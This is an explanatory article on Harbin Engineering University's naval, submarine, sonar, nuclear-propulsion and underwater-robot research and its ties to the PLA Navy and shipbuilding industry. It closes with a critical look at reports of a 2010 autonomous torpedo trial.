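# Harbin Engineering University: naval, underwater and autonomous systems research

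## How a military institute became a university for the Navy

Harbin Engineering University (HEU, 哈尔滨工程大学) is a public university in Harbin, the capital of Heilongjiang province in north-east China. It specialises in ships, underwater acoustics, nuclear engineering and marine robots. It interests people who follow military AI because radio hardly penetrates seawater, so an uncrewed craft far below the surface has to navigate, interpret its sonar and choose its next move with little or no human help. HEU researches these tasks and trains engineers for them. It also has long-standing ties to the Navy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and to China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), the state group that builds most Chinese warships. It is harder to establish how close those ties are, because most of the evidence comes from the university itself or from foreign analysts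 who study it as a security risk.

An unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) is any underwater craft without a crew. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is a UUV that carries out its mission without a cable or a human operator. A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) is a UUV that a person steers, usually through a cable. An unmanned surface vehicle (USV) is a boat without a crew.

### From Hajungong to the present name

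The PLA opened its Military Engineering Institute in Harbin on 1 September 1953. According to Harbin Engineering University's 2023–24 undergraduate teaching report, it was the first school in China to teach military engineering at university level. Chinese writers still shorten its name to Hajungong (哈军工). Mao Zedong issued its founding instructions. Chen Geng, one of the PLA's most senior generals, served as both president and political commissar. The government counted the institute among the 156 major projects of its first five-year plan, and in 1959 the Communist Party leadership named it one of 20 national key universities.

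In 1966 the institute left the armed forces and became the Harbin Engineering Institute. HEU omits this step from its recent teaching report. The source is an apparently older self-description reproduced on Jobui, a Chinese recruitment site. Some characters are missing from that copy, including the word "military" in the phrase about leaving the military, but the meaning is clear enough from context.

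The military institute was broken up in 1970. Its naval engineering department stayed on the old site and formed the core of a new Harbin Shipbuilding Engineering Institute (哈尔滨船舶工程学院). Another branch remained part of the military. *Chinese university claiming ties to US schools flagged as military threat*, an article on Campus Reform, a conservative American site about universities, traces the parent institute to today's National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands China's armed forces. HEU is therefore the naval branch of the original institute, and it ended up under civilian ministries.

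The military stopped running the school in 1966, but since 1970 it has always been under bodies responsible for building ships or arms. The shipbuilding institute answered first to the Sixth Ministry of Machine Building, which ran China's shipyards, then to the state shipbuilding corporation from which today's CSSC descends, and then to the Commission for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (COSTIND). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs the university now. It took its present name in 1994.

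### The Seven Sons and the "three seas"

MIIT oversees the Chinese defence industry through SASTIND, the successor to COSTIND. MIIT also runs seven universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence" (国防七子). They are HEU, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology.

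When Joske (2019) surveyed the seven universities in *China Defence Universities Tracker* for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, more than 10,000 of their graduates were entering the defence sector each year, just under 30% of those who found jobs. All seven held accreditation to work on top-secret weapons projects, and about half of their research spending went on defence. Joske gives individual figures for that share only for Harbin Institute of Technology (52% in 2018) and Beihang (roughly 60%), so they are only a loose guide to HEU's.

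HEU sums up its fields as "three seas and one nuclear" (三海一核): the shipbuilding industry, naval equipment, ocean development and the use of nuclear energy. Its stated purpose thus puts equipment for the Navy on the same footing as civilian shipbuilding. HEU describes itself as the only research university in China devoted entirely to ships, the sea and nuclear power. It reports that its naval architecture and ocean engineering came first in the latest national assessment of disciplines, with nuclear science fourth and control science joint sixth. Most of its roughly 33,000 full-time students study engineering. HEU offers degrees in underwater acoustics, marine robots and artificial intelligence, as well as in law, English and finance.

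HEU's leaders advertise its military heritage and count more than 200 generals among the alumni of the school and its predecessors. When Xi Jinping visited on 7 September 2023, for the 70th anniversary, he told the university to carry on the Hajungong tradition and keep close to the needs of a strong country and a strong military. But in *《“军工铸魂、学科筑基、能力引领、平台赋能”船海学科人才培养创新与实践》成果总结*, a summary of teaching reforms at HEU's Qingdao base, 秦, 陈 and other teachers complained that students on defence-oriented courses lacked a sense of mission. They also described marine technology as a field where military and civilian uses are markedly fused.

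### What the Navy signed up to

In 2007 the Navy renewed its ties with the university by joining COSTIND, the Ministry of Education and the Heilongjiang government in an agreement to "jointly build" (共建) it. Chinese agencies often make such agreements for universities that belong to other bodies. Joske counted 101 that SASTIND or its predecessor had made since 1999, and described their purpose as increasing defence research and training and working more closely with arms companies.

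The most detailed English account of the Navy's agreement is an older ASPI profile of HEU. A copy sits in a public dataset at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-security response centre. The latest events in it date from 2019 and its employment figure from 2017, so it describes the university as it stood at the end of the last decade. ASPI's analysts wrote there that the Navy became a "supervising agency" in 2007 and committed itself to developing HEU as a platform for research on military technology and for training defence personnel. (In the sentence that introduces the tie they typed "HIT", the abbreviation of the neighbouring Harbin Institute of Technology, but plainly meant HEU.)

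A year after the agreement, HEU set up a Defence Education Institute to train reserve officers. The institute had trained at least 1,700 by the time of the profile, or about 150 a year if that count runs to 2019. The Navy was then recruiting more officers from outside its own academies, by sponsoring students at civilian universities and by directly hiring graduates with technical degrees. As an engineering school with a naval past, HEU was an obvious source of both.

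Harbin Engineering University's graduate employment report for 2019, *2019年毕业生就业质量年度报告*, lists 69 graduates who joined the armed forces and their affiliated units. The Navy's Political Work Department took 47 of them, all with bachelor's degrees. These 47 were probably that year's graduates of the officer programme, although HEU does not label them as such. If they were, either the intake had fallen well below the earlier average, or the figure of 1,700 includes officers who went elsewhere. Recruitment has continued. The university's 2023–24 teaching report describes special job fairs for the armed forces, with publicity for both active-service and civilian posts.

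ASPI also recorded a joint laboratory between HEU and the PLA Navy Coatings Analysis and Detection Center, but did not describe its work. Navies use coatings to protect ships from rust and marine growth and, on submarines, to absorb sonar, so the name alone does not show how sensitive the research is.

Whether the Navy still holds its formal role is unclear. HEU lists its new joint builders from 2019 as MIIT, the Ministry of Education, the Heilongjiang government and the city of Harbin, but not the Navy. MDWiki's *Harbin Engineering University*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists the Navy alongside these four parties, but it appears to combine two separate lists. The Navy's omission in 2019 does not prove that it withdrew. COSTIND, another signatory of the 2007 agreement, had been abolished by then, and the second agreement may simply have updated the paperwork. ASPI's word "supervising"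 is also somewhat stronger than the Chinese wording. HEU uses the term for subordination (隶属) only for its successive parent bodies, now MIIT, and places the Navy among the joint builders.

The armed forces also had a role at HEU that did not depend on this agreement. HEU's laboratories for underwater acoustics and underwater vehicles are both defence key laboratories, which the state designates and funds for defence research, and both hold the highest grade. Joske found that the PLA and SASTIND jointly supervise every laboratory of that grade. China had 74 of them by 2009, and Joske located 39 in civilian universities.

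### Classrooms and jobs at the shipbuilding group

HEU's tie to CSSC is easier to follow because the university advertises it to applicants. The best single source is *2025年哈尔滨工程大学卓越工程师培养项目招生简章*, its admissions brochure for special engineering programmes run with employers. The Ministry of Education has backed HEU and CSSC in founding a joint national college for engineers. The two also share several national key laboratories, including ones for intelligent marine vehicles, hydrodynamics and the structural safety of ships.

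The main partners for the brochure's ship and ocean engineering class are three CSSC institutes, the 702nd (China Ship Scientific Research Center), the 708th and the 719th. Students work on the partners' current projects. HEU lists one project as a study of the local strength of an "XX model" and of how it breaks ice when surfacing. HEU uses "XX" to withhold the model's name, but an object that surfaces through ice is presumably a submarine or something shaped like one.

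A second class, on "underwater information", is much larger, with 50 supervisors from the university and 60 from outside. Its partners include CSSC's Systems Engineering Research Institute, the 715th, 726th and 760th institutes, and the Institute of Acoustics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Students spend their first year on coursework in Harbin and the next two at a partner organisation, where they write a thesis on one of its engineering problems. Subjects include sonar simulation, sensor design and acoustic countermeasures, which jam or deceive an enemy's sonar. The arrangement gives CSSC a say in what HEU teaches and a first look at potential recruits.

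Joint research began before these classes. HEU and the China Ship Scientific Research Center led development of a "numerical tank", software that replaces some physical tests of ship models, and released its first version in 2015. In 2021 they began a project for MIIT on engineering software for shipbuilding, with the research centre as lead institution and HEU professor Xia Guihua in charge. The brochure also covers civilian partners, and one of its classes trains students in smart farming with an agricultural software company.

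In its training plan for engineering master's students, Harbin Engineering University (2024) named CSSC as a close partner in research and teaching, and said the ocean engineering branch aims to serve coastal defence and develop the marine economy. HEU's party secretary and president met the chairman of CSSC, Xu Peng, on 26 February 2025. Harbin Engineering University (2025) reported that they discussed joint projects, shared research platforms and staff training, but did not mention a signed agreement. None of these documents gives the amount or terms of CSSC's payments to the university.

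Hiring is the part of the relationship with hard numbers. In 2019 CSSC and its sister group, China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation (CSIC), still recruited separately. The employment report for that year has these figures for some of the largest employers:

| Employer | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (telecommunications) | 24 | 150 | 2 | 176 |
| CSIC (now part of CSSC) | 28 | 127 | 16 | 171 |
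| AVIC (aircraft) | 37 | 99 | 3 | 139 |
| CASIC (missiles) | 22 | 68 | 9 | 99 |
| CETC (military electronics) | 12 | 79 | 6 | 97 |
| CNNC (nuclear) | 40 | 35 | 4 | 79 |
| Armed forces and affiliated units | 49 | 20 | 0 | 69 |
| CSSC | 44 | 20 | 4 | 68 |

CSIC has since merged into CSSC. Together the two groups hired 239 graduates of that class, about 7% of those who found work. Counted as one company, they would be the largest employer of that class, ahead of Huawei.

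Roughly a quarter to two-fifths of graduates enter the wider defence sector, and the evidence doesn't allow a more precise figure. HEU put 1,438 of its 2019 graduates, or 43.24% of those in work, in its "main fields". But that group includes people at other universities and research institutes, and 516 of the 1,438 are in an unspecified category of other supporting organisations. Without those 516, the share is about 28%. ASPI's profile put 36.46% of employed 2017 graduates in the defence sector, and HEU's 2023–24 report put about 40% in the defence industry. These definitions probably differ, so the rise from one figure to the next may not reflect a real change.

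HEU awarded 7,615 degrees in June 2025, according to the university's *Graduation Ceremony and Degree Conferral for the Class of 2025* (2025), compared with 5,843 graduates in 2019. Nearly all of the increase is in master's degrees, the level at which CSIC did most of its hiring.

### How ASPI judges the risk

ASPI built its tracker for foreign universities, companies and governments deciding whether to work with a Chinese institution. It rates most institutions as low, medium, high or very high risk. *The 2025 expansion* (2025) explains that ASPI's analysts fill in a matrix for each institution, recording how many defence laboratories and defence research topics it has, how closely it works with arms companies, what kind of agency supervises it, and whether anyone there has a known link to espionage or other alleged misconduct. They add further factors case by case. In 2019 they rated 20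 civilian universities as very high risk.

ASPI gives Harbin Institute of Technology a "very high" rating because of its top-secret credentials, its many defence laboratories and research areas, its place on foreign sanctions lists, its industry ties and its links to economic espionage. Much of this also applies to HEU, which holds the same credentials and hosts defence laboratories. The United States restricts exports to it, and Canada lists it among research organisations with military or state-security connections, as OpenSanctions' *Harbin Engineering University* records.

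Such a rating measures how close a university is to the armed forces, so a prospective partner cannot use it to determine whether a given project at HEU has a military purpose. ASPI itself warns against using the ratings as an automatic blacklist. Critics can fairly point out that the US State Department helped fund the tracker's launch in 2019, though ASPI says it produces the work independently. The funding matters less in HEU's case because the university's own publications confirm the main points: the Navy's 2007 agreement, the parent ministry, and the large share of graduates who go into defence work.

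The bigger weakness is that the information on officer training and the Navy's agreement is old. ASPI now reserves most of its tracker's 186 profiles for paying users, but it publishes short notes on changes. Its additions on HEU between July and November 2026 cover a new college named after the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, an international alliance for training nuclear specialists, connections with Pakistan, and a joint research declaration with a technological university in Osh, Kyrgyzstan. None of them updates the number of officers trained or the status of the Navy's agreement.

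## Research for submarines: hulls, sonar and nuclear propulsion

Hull design, sonar and nuclear propulsion are HEU's oldest fields, and the military institute was working on all three by 1958. HEU still works on them, but tracing its research into actual submarines is much harder. China keeps the details of submarine production secret while publicizing its breakthroughs. It also routinely spreads disinformation about advanced weapons, according to *China's Submarine Industrial Base* (Kirchberger, 2023), a report for the US Naval War College.

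### From an experimental submarine to multi-hulled boats

Deng Sanrui, who headed the shipbuilding section of the institute's naval department, led the design of China's first experimental submarine in 1958. It was 15 metres long, weighed about 30 tonnes and passed its sea trial at Lüshun, a port in north-east China, at the end of 1959. These details come from a 2020 obituary of Deng on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, which draws on HEU's website.

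The little boat was a test vehicle for a larger one, the Type 032, a coastal submarine of 400 to 500 tonnes with four torpedo tubes. *China's First Advanced Submarine Type-032 1958*, an article on the naval website Covert Shores, traces its shape to the USS Albacore, an American experimental submarine with a rounded nose, a teardrop-shaped hull and a single propeller at the tail. Chinese yards were then building Soviet Whiskey-class boats, which owed much to a German design from the Second World War, so Deng was attempting a very large jump. The Type 032 needed a new diesel engine, silver-zinc batteries and construction methods that were beyond Chinese industry, and the project ended with the test boat. The chief designer came from the Harbin institute, but Shanghai Jiaotong University and the Jiangnan Shipyard ran the project.

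In *Selected as One of the 2025 Top 10 Global Engineering Achievements* (2025), HEU claims a "key role" in the design of China's first nuclear submarine, the Type 091. The documented role is narrower. Deng Sanrui was general design consultant, according to Huanqiu and to Our China Story's *Father of China's submarines Deng Sanrui passed away*. Neither account records what he advised, and the two are so alike that they probably share a source.

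A 2026 article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily names a different man, Huang Xuhua, as chief designer of China's first-generation nuclear submarines. His colleagues disagreed over whether to use a conventional or a teardrop hull. Huang pressed for the teardrop, gathered test data to support it and won Marshal Nie Rongzhen's backing. Deng had drawn a teardrop submarine years earlier. The Covert Shores article notes some resemblance between the two designs but cautions against overstating the link. The first Type 091 was launched on 26 December 1970 and, according to China Daily's *Researcher assisted on 1st nuclear submarine*, entered the Navy in 1974.

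HEU has since worked on many kinds of surface craft. Its *Overview* of its research lists China's first hydrofoil, a boat that rises onto underwater wings at speed to reduce drag. The university also has a defence laboratory that studies the resistance, motion in waves and structure of multi-hull ships. HEU's *Key Discipline Laboratory of National Defense for Multi-Hull Ship Technologies* (2017) reports that the defence science agency's evaluators approved the laboratory in November 2012.

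One of that laboratory's experiments, reported in *Experimental study on a high-speed trimaran-planing boat* (Sun, Zou and colleagues, 2011), tested models of a planing boat (one that skims over the water) with a smaller hull on each side. The researchers varied the models' weight and centre of gravity, and measured the drag, the angle at which each model ran and how far it rose. They also tested strips that deflect spray. The side hulls increased the lift from the air and improved performance at high speed, which is useful for fast patrol boats but has little relevance to submarines.

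Internal waves travel along the boundary between layers of seawater of different density and can carry a submerged vehicle up or down without warning. To judge whether underwater vehicles could travel safely through them, HEU built up the technology for a test tank holding two layers of fluid, along with simulations. HEU's *Joint Research and Development of Internal Wave Navigation Safety Simulation Evaluation System* (2018) describes the tank technology as introduced, digested and absorbed, the usual Chinese wording for learning from imported equipment.

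### How noise gives a submarine away

Sound travels much farther through seawater than light or radio waves, so navies mostly find submerged submarines by listening for them. Water flowing over the hull makes some of the noise as it becomes turbulent around bumps and openings. The propeller adds a regular beat as its blades cut through the uneven flow behind the hull. If the propeller turns too fast, the pressure on its blades drops so low that bubbles form and collapse loudly, an effect called cavitation. Pumps, turbines and gears also shake the hull at steady frequencies, which a listener can pick out from the random noise of the sea.

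China's current ballistic-missile submarine, the Type 094, has a hump over its missile compartment and flood openings below the missile hatches. At higher speeds, these make it easier to detect than some Soviet designs of the 1970s, according to *China's Undersea Warfare*, Kirchberger's 2023 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Kirchberger expects its successor, the Type 096, to lose the hump and probably to replace the propeller with a pump jet, whose blades turn inside a duct. To reduce machinery noise, designers put equipment on a raft that rests on flexible mounts, so less vibration reaches the hull.

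HEU lists vibration and noise reduction among its strengths, but it does not name a submarine that uses the results. Kirchberger associates this work mainly with institutes of CSSC. The 702nd Institute studies hydrodynamics, vibration and noise, the 701st has a defence laboratory for acoustic stealth, and the 704th works on reducing vibration. HEU has joint projects with the 702nd and 701st, so some of its research may well reach submarines through them.

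### Listening with passive sonar

Passive sonar detects a target by listening for the sound it makes, without sending out a pulse. Engineers estimate its range with a simple sum in decibels, a scale on which every 10 dB means ten times as much power. They start with the source level (SL), the strength of the submarine's sound one metre away. They subtract the transmission loss (TL) on the way to the listener and the background noise (NL) at the listener's position. Then they add the array gain (AG), the advantage of combining many hydrophones, or underwater microphones. Detection is possible if the result is at least the detection threshold (DT), the margin over noise that the equipment or operator needs:

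SL − TL − NL + AG ≥ DT

Here is an illustrative example, with numbers that do not describe any real submarine. The source level is 120 dB, the noise 65 dB, the array gain 15 dB and the threshold 5 dB, with all the levels measured in the same frequency band. The largest loss that still allows detection is

TL = 120 − 65 + 15 − 5 = 65 dB

If the sound spreads out equally in every direction, the loss is 20 log₁₀(r), where r is the distance in metres. A loss of 65 dB corresponds to about 1,800 m. If the submarine is 10 dB quieter, the allowed loss falls to 55 dB, or about 560 m. This cuts the range by a factor of about three and the area that one listener can cover by a factor of ten. A navy would need roughly ten times as many listeners to search the same stretch of sea.

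In shallow seas, the surface and the bottom trap sound, so it spreads mostly sideways and fades more slowly. The listener hears farther, but reducing the source level by 10 dB can then cut that range to as little as a tenth. The formula also shows why published noise figures are often of little use. Kirchberger quotes a Chinese commentator's estimate of less than 105 dB for the Type 096, but that figure can't be converted into a range without the frequency band.

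The 15 dB of array gain in the example would take about 32 ordinary hydrophones under ideal conditions. Submarines can tow them on a long cable, as Chinese attack submarines have done since the third Type 093. An ordinary hydrophone measures only pressure, which is the same whichever way the sound is travelling, so finding the direction means comparing the signals from several hydrophones.

A vector hydrophone can find the bearing of a sound source from a single point. It measures pressure and the small motion of the water along two or three axes. The motion alone gives the line along which the sound is travelling but not which way, because the water moves back and forth. In a passing sound wave, however, the water moves forward when the pressure is high and backward when it is low. Multiplying the pressure by the motion along each axis and averaging over time therefore gives a vector that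 points the way the sound is travelling. For example, if the averages are 0.87 towards the north and 0.50 towards the east, the sound is heading 30 degrees east of north, so its source is in the opposite direction, on a bearing of 210 degrees.

Noise arriving evenly from all sides tends to cancel out in this average, and a single vector hydrophone can provide up to about 6 dB of gain. This makes it attractive for small underwater vehicles, which have no room for a long array. However, vibration from the vehicle can register as water motion, and two sources at the same frequency can produce a single false bearing.

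### The acoustics laboratory and its partners

HEU's work on sonar began in 1953, when the military institute started a degree course that the university calls the first of its kind in China. The university's *History* of its acoustics college credits Yang Shi'e with founding the college in 1961 and leading China's first large acoustic survey of the deep sea, completed in 1994. That year COSTIND approved plans for the Key Laboratory of Underwater Acoustic Science and Technology. The State Council, China's cabinet, designated it a national laboratory in 2001.

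The laboratory's field includes openly military work. In its 2025 brochure for engineering students, Harbin Engineering University describes its "underwater information" class as combining training with joint work on major defence projects, but does not name the projects. Yang Desen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, leads the class for the university. His counterpart from industry is He Yuan'an, a former chief expert at CSSC.

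In fibre-optic hydrophones, sound slightly stretches and squeezes a coil of glass fibre, which changes the light passing through it. Many of these sensors can share a cable with no electronics in the water. HEU's optics researchers have worked for more than ten years with a Wuhan company, Puhui Marine Optoelectronic Technology, and the partnership won a first prize for defence inventions in 2023. The researchers also exchanged patents for shares in a new company that focuses on deep-sea hydrophones and special cables.

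According to Kirchberger, HEU is one of several Chinese institutions working with Russian counterparts on fibre-optic hydrophones and on acoustic communication under Arctic ice. Their joint symposiums, which had begun by mid-2019, brought together more than 100 experts from 30 military research facilities and companies. Kirchberger found Russia's openness surprising in such a sensitive field.

The clearest examples of HEU's acoustic equipment in use are the positioning systems aboard three crewed exploration submersibles, the Jiaolong, the Shenhai Yongshi and the Fendouzhe. Such systems typically locate a vehicle from the travel time and direction of sound signals. The Fendouzhe has reached 10,909 m in the Mariana Trench, a depth from which sound takes about seven seconds to reach the surface.

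HEU's contribution to the sonars on Chinese submarines is much less clear. According to Kirchberger, China bought French and American sonar technology before 1989, and most of its modern sonar designs draw on equipment that came with Russian Kilo-class submarines. The 715th institute, one of HEU's teaching partners, develops sonar for CSSC.

### Nuclear propulsion and the nuclear industry

The military institute opened a course in nuclear power plants in 1958, the year China's leaders approved work on a nuclear submarine. Harbin Engineering University set up a separate college for the subject in 2005. By December 2024 the college had 91 full-time academic staff and 1,766 students, 303 of them doctoral.

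China's nuclear submarines appear to use pressurised-water reactors. Uranium atoms split in the core and heat water, which stays liquid because it is under high pressure. Pumps circulate this water through a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water. The steam spins a turbine, which turns the propeller through gears or generates electricity for a motor. Seawater then cools the steam back to liquid, and the cycle starts again. None of this needs air, so a nuclear submarine can stay submerged for months, whereas a diesel-electric one has to take in air to run its engines. The drawback is the noise from the pumps, turbines and gears.

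A ship's reactor also has to change power quickly. When the captain orders more speed, the turbine draws more steam and the water returns to the core cooler. Cooler water is denser and slows down more neutrons, which makes further fission more likely, so the power rises. Simulation software calculates these effects in small time steps. Engineers can use it to see what happens if a pump stops or a pipe breaks, without risking a real reactor, and instructors can use it to train operators. In *Advanced nuclear energy simulation technology* (2023), Harbin Engineering University says it aims to create a virtual nuclear power system that would replace most experiments.

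HEU describes its nuclear research differently to different audiences. On an English page about international cooperation in nuclear safety and simulation, it presents the peaceful use of nuclear energy as its starting point. Its Chinese brochure for engineering students lists reactor accidents, the flow of heat and water in reactors, and nuclear power system design among "key defence fields". Both descriptions can be true, because civilian and naval reactors share much of the same physics. HEU's joint laboratory with China Nuclear Power Engineering has helped improve the Hualong, a civilian reactor. The university also teaches passive safety, which includes cooling a reactor without pumps by letting hot water rise and cold water sink. The same effect could let a submarine run more quietly at low speed, but the brochure does not mention that use.

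China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the main state nuclear group, is a long-standing partner of HEU. HEU's reactor researchers helped to establish the China Nuclear Industry Safety and Simulation Technology Research Institute. On 12 December 2025 HEU and CNNC signed an agreement to deepen their cooperation. Harbin Engineering University's *HEU Holds Conference on High-Quality Development of Nuclear Science and Technology Discipline* (2025) describes the ceremony, where an official from SASTIND, the defence industry agency, praised the nuclear college's contribution to national defence. The college also signed an agreement with its counterpart at the Naval University of Engineering, one of the Navy's own schools. HEU did not publish the terms, which could cover anything from student exchanges to reactor research.

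On 27 December HEU and the China Institute of Atomic Energy opened a joint laboratory for particle accelerators, according to Harbin Engineering University's *HEU and China Institute of Atomic Energy Establish Joint Laboratory* (2026). The ceremony was in Huludao, where China builds its nuclear submarines, but the announcement does not connect the laboratory with the shipyard. In July 2026 HEU set up a research centre with CNNC's think tank to study nuclear strategy, industrial policy and international governance. Harbin Engineering University (2026) reported that the think tank's chairman called HEU a key source of talent and research for CNNC.

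### HEU's place in China's submarine programme

China has more than 60 submarines and is beginning to build much better nuclear-powered ones. Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, written for the same US commission, argues that China's early nuclear submarines worked but were not effective. Considerable Russian help began around 1996. China then adapted Russian reactors, sound-isolating mounts, towed sonars and torpedoes to its own needs. Erickson attributes part of China's recent progress in making submarines quieter to Russian technology, some of it obtained through espionage.

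China's newest submarines include the Type 093B, which can launch cruise missiles from vertical tubes. Erickson thinks the coming Type 095 attack submarine could approach the performance of Russia's Improved Akula I class, and that the Type 096 could be about as quiet. That would be a big advance, although American submarines would remain stealthier. In one setback, the first Type 041, a smaller nuclear-powered submarine built in Wuhan, apparently sank at its pier.

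Kirchberger's testimony includes a long table of organisations that contribute to Chinese submarine warfare, but HEU is not in it. She credits CSSC's 719th institute with developing all of China's nuclear-powered submarines, including their reactors, and the 701st with developing small and medium-sized submarines. She does not claim the list is complete, and most entries are companies and industrial institutes, so the omission does not rule out a supporting role for HEU.

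HEU's brochure provides some evidence of such a role. It mentions several major research projects with the 701st, 702nd and 719th institutes, in areas that include ship-design software and polar equipment. The polar work may be relevant to submarines. Kirchberger cites two 2018 papers by Ye Liyu and colleagues as signs of Chinese interest in the Arctic. One models a submarine surfacing through ice, and the other, published in HEU's own journal, models a propeller hitting ice. The student project on the ice-breaking "XX model" also points to a possible link with submarines. Together, these sources suggest that HEU helps submarine designers calculate whether a hull can survive breaking through ice, but they do not identify the class of submarine.

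## The first underwater robots, the 2010 sea test and US export controls

The team that builds HEU's underwater robots grew out of Teaching and Research Office 103, part of the same naval department that gave rise to the university's submarine research. Harbin Engineering University (2023), in *Institute of Marine Vehicle Technology*, credits Deng Sanrui, who designed the 1958 experimental submarine, with starting the work on intelligent underwater robots, and lists Xu Yuru, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, among those who continued it. The university does not say when Deng began. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, dates HEU's research on underwater vehicles to the 1980s and its first series of AUVs, the Smart Water (智水), to 1991.

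### The laboratory and its early vehicles

The best account of the early sea trials is *智能水下机器人研究进展* (Pang and Jiu, 2015), a review of Chinese and foreign AUVs by two researchers at HEU's underwater vehicle laboratory. In the summer of 2000, a medium-sized AUV recognised underwater targets, avoided obstacles, planned a safe route and simulated a task at sea, all without an operator. In trials between 2003 and 2005, a medium-sized vehicle covered long distances, mapped the targets it found and simulated clearing them. This sounds like mine clearance, though Pang and Jiu don't mention mines in this passage. They identify the vehicles only as "a certain series" (某系列), much as HEU's admissions brochure uses "XX model" in place of a name.

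The vehicle tested in 2003–05 carried instruments for working out its position underwater. A fibre-optic compass gave its heading, and a Doppler log gave its speed from the change in pitch of returning sound. Errors build up as the vehicle travels. A heading error of one degree puts it about 175 m off course after 10 km.

The laboratory was a defence project from the start. According to Harbin Engineering University's *Underwater Robotics Technology Key Laboratory* (2023), COSTIND and the PLA's equipment department approved it in November 2002, and SASTIND accepted the finished laboratory in February 2010. Its researchers were to study control systems, the sensing of targets and surroundings, and adaptation to conditions at sea. They have since taken on more than a hundred projects for clients including the Navy's equipment department and civilian ministries. The laboratory's team values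 its contracts since 2016 at about 380 million yuan, but does not separate military from civilian money. Harbin Engineering University's *Institute of Marine Robotics Technology (MaRTI)* gives the laboratory's current name as the National Key Laboratory of Autonomous Marine Vehicle Technology.

The other main developer is the Shenyang Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It built China's first ROV, the HR-01, in the 1980s. In June 1992 it began working with Russian partners on an AUV based on their MT-88. The resulting CR-01 could dive to 6,000 m and run for about ten hours. It completed a survey in the Pacific in June 1997. A later refit of its successor, the CR-02, produced the Qianlong-1, which could run for 24 hours. In 2015 Pang and Jiu called it the only Chinese AUV able to work at 6,000 m.

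HEU had nothing comparable at that depth, and its newest deep vehicle had reached 2,000 m in the South China Sea. The laboratory concentrated on planning, decision-making and recognising underwater targets, which matter more for naval work than great depth. It also made progress on endurance. In September 2013 its Hailing AUV travelled 249 km in 40 hours at a depth of 40 m. In October 2015 a vehicle based on the Hailing followed sound signals into a funnel-shaped dock, where it could exchange data and recharge without plugs. HEU had also sent three AUVs to sea in formation, which Pang and Jiu describe as a first for China. Even so, they judged that Chinese AUVs were still experimental and not yet reliable enough to sell.

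### The test with a torpedo

On 2 July 2021, Liang Guolong and colleagues at HEU published a paper in the university's journal about a much more aggressive trial. Foreign coverage of it goes back to one article, Stephen Chen's *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s* in the South China Morning Post.

In Chen's account, the researchers programmed an uncrewed submarine in 2010 to patrol a set route about 10 metres below the surface. Elsewhere they deployed a mock submarine that imitated the noise of a real one. The vehicle switched to combat mode when its sonar picked up the noise from a distance. According to a passage from Chen's article quoted in DroneDJ's *China develops a fully autonomous underwater attack drone* (2021), it then circled in a hexagon and pointed its sonar at various sources of sound, while software tried to filter out the background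 noise and identify the target. A torpedo without a live charge then hit the mock submarine. It is unclear from Chen's wording, "one torpedo fired by the drone", whether others missed.

Chen does not explain the hexagon, but it was probably meant to let the vehicle work out its distance from a target. A vehicle that only listens can measure the direction of a sound but not its distance. If it moves and takes a second bearing, the two lines cross at the target. For example, if a stationary target starts at right angles to the vehicle's course and its bearing shifts 14 degrees backward after the vehicle travels 500 m, the target is 500 / tan 14°, or about 2,000 m, from the starting point. Each side of a hexagon would give the vehicle a steady course on which to take another pair of bearings.

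### What Liang wrote and what the newspaper inferred

According to Chen, the researchers called the trial China's first attempt to simulate tracking and sinking a submarine "with the complete absence of humans in an open environment". Liang wrote that every subsystem of an uncrewed submarine, from target detection to the control of its own settings, "must have completely independent decision-making capabilities". This requirement doesn't establish that the 2010 vehicle had those capabilities, but DroneDJ used the sentence to describe what the vehicle contained.

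The researchers gave no precise location for the trial. The newspaper inferred the Taiwan Strait from partial coordinates on one of their maps, which suggested the coast of Fujian province, "in or near" the strait. The inference is reasonable, since much of Fujian's coast faces Taiwan, but DroneDJ then reported the location as something the researchers had described themselves. A trial off Fujian would not show that they were preparing for a war over Taiwan.

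Chen also reported that the military had funded a secret project and partially declassified it by allowing publication, but named no source for either point. The programme was no longer secret by then, as Pang and Jiu had described its sea trials in a public journal six years earlier. In one set of trials, from 2009 to 2011, a medium-sized AUV autonomously tracked a single underwater target by sound. The torpedo shot, which Pang and Jiu did not mention, was the main new information in 2021.

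Outsiders also found this part the hardest to believe. The War Zone's *China Tested An AI-Controlled Submarine-Hunting Underwater Drone A Decade Ago* noted that Chen did not describe the vehicle's power supply, its performance or how it classified sounds. If the torpedo was of normal size, the vehicle was probably very large, perhaps like the US Navy's 51-foot Orca. China's large UUV, the HSU-001, was not publicly known until 2019.

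The War Zone also reported the doubts of David Hambling, who had written about the test for Forbes. Hambling thought a university was unlikely to handle even an unarmed weapon in early trials, and suggested that the team might have simulated the launch. He could not find the paper on the journal's website, and noted that the South China Morning Post had previously run stories about extraordinary Chinese weapons, such as a laser rifle, that never materialised.

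In reply to the first doubt, The War Zone argued persuasively that a weapon on one of HEU's trials would not be so strange, given the university's long ties to the armed forces. Its reply to the second, that the journal might have left a classified paper off its lists, is weaker because the point of Chen's story was that the authors had been allowed to publish. A simpler explanation is that the journal was slow to update its website.

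Pang and Jiu's review suggests that an HEU vehicle probably did detect and follow a submarine-like sound around 2010, though they and Liang may not have been describing the same trial. If they were, the "medium-sized" vehicle is unlikely to have carried a full-size torpedo, which weighs more than a tonne. It could have fired a small one, or none at all. The only evidence for the launch is still one newspaper's interpretation of one paper.

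### Remote control, a fixed sequence or a choice of target

Even if every detail is right, the test shows less autonomy than the word "autonomous" suggests. Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle and decides when to fire. In a pre-programmed sequence, the vehicle follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, such as circling if a sound matches a stored pattern and firing if the match is good enough. A vehicle that chooses its own target has to compare several possible targets in a situation its designers did not arrange and decide which, if any, to attack.

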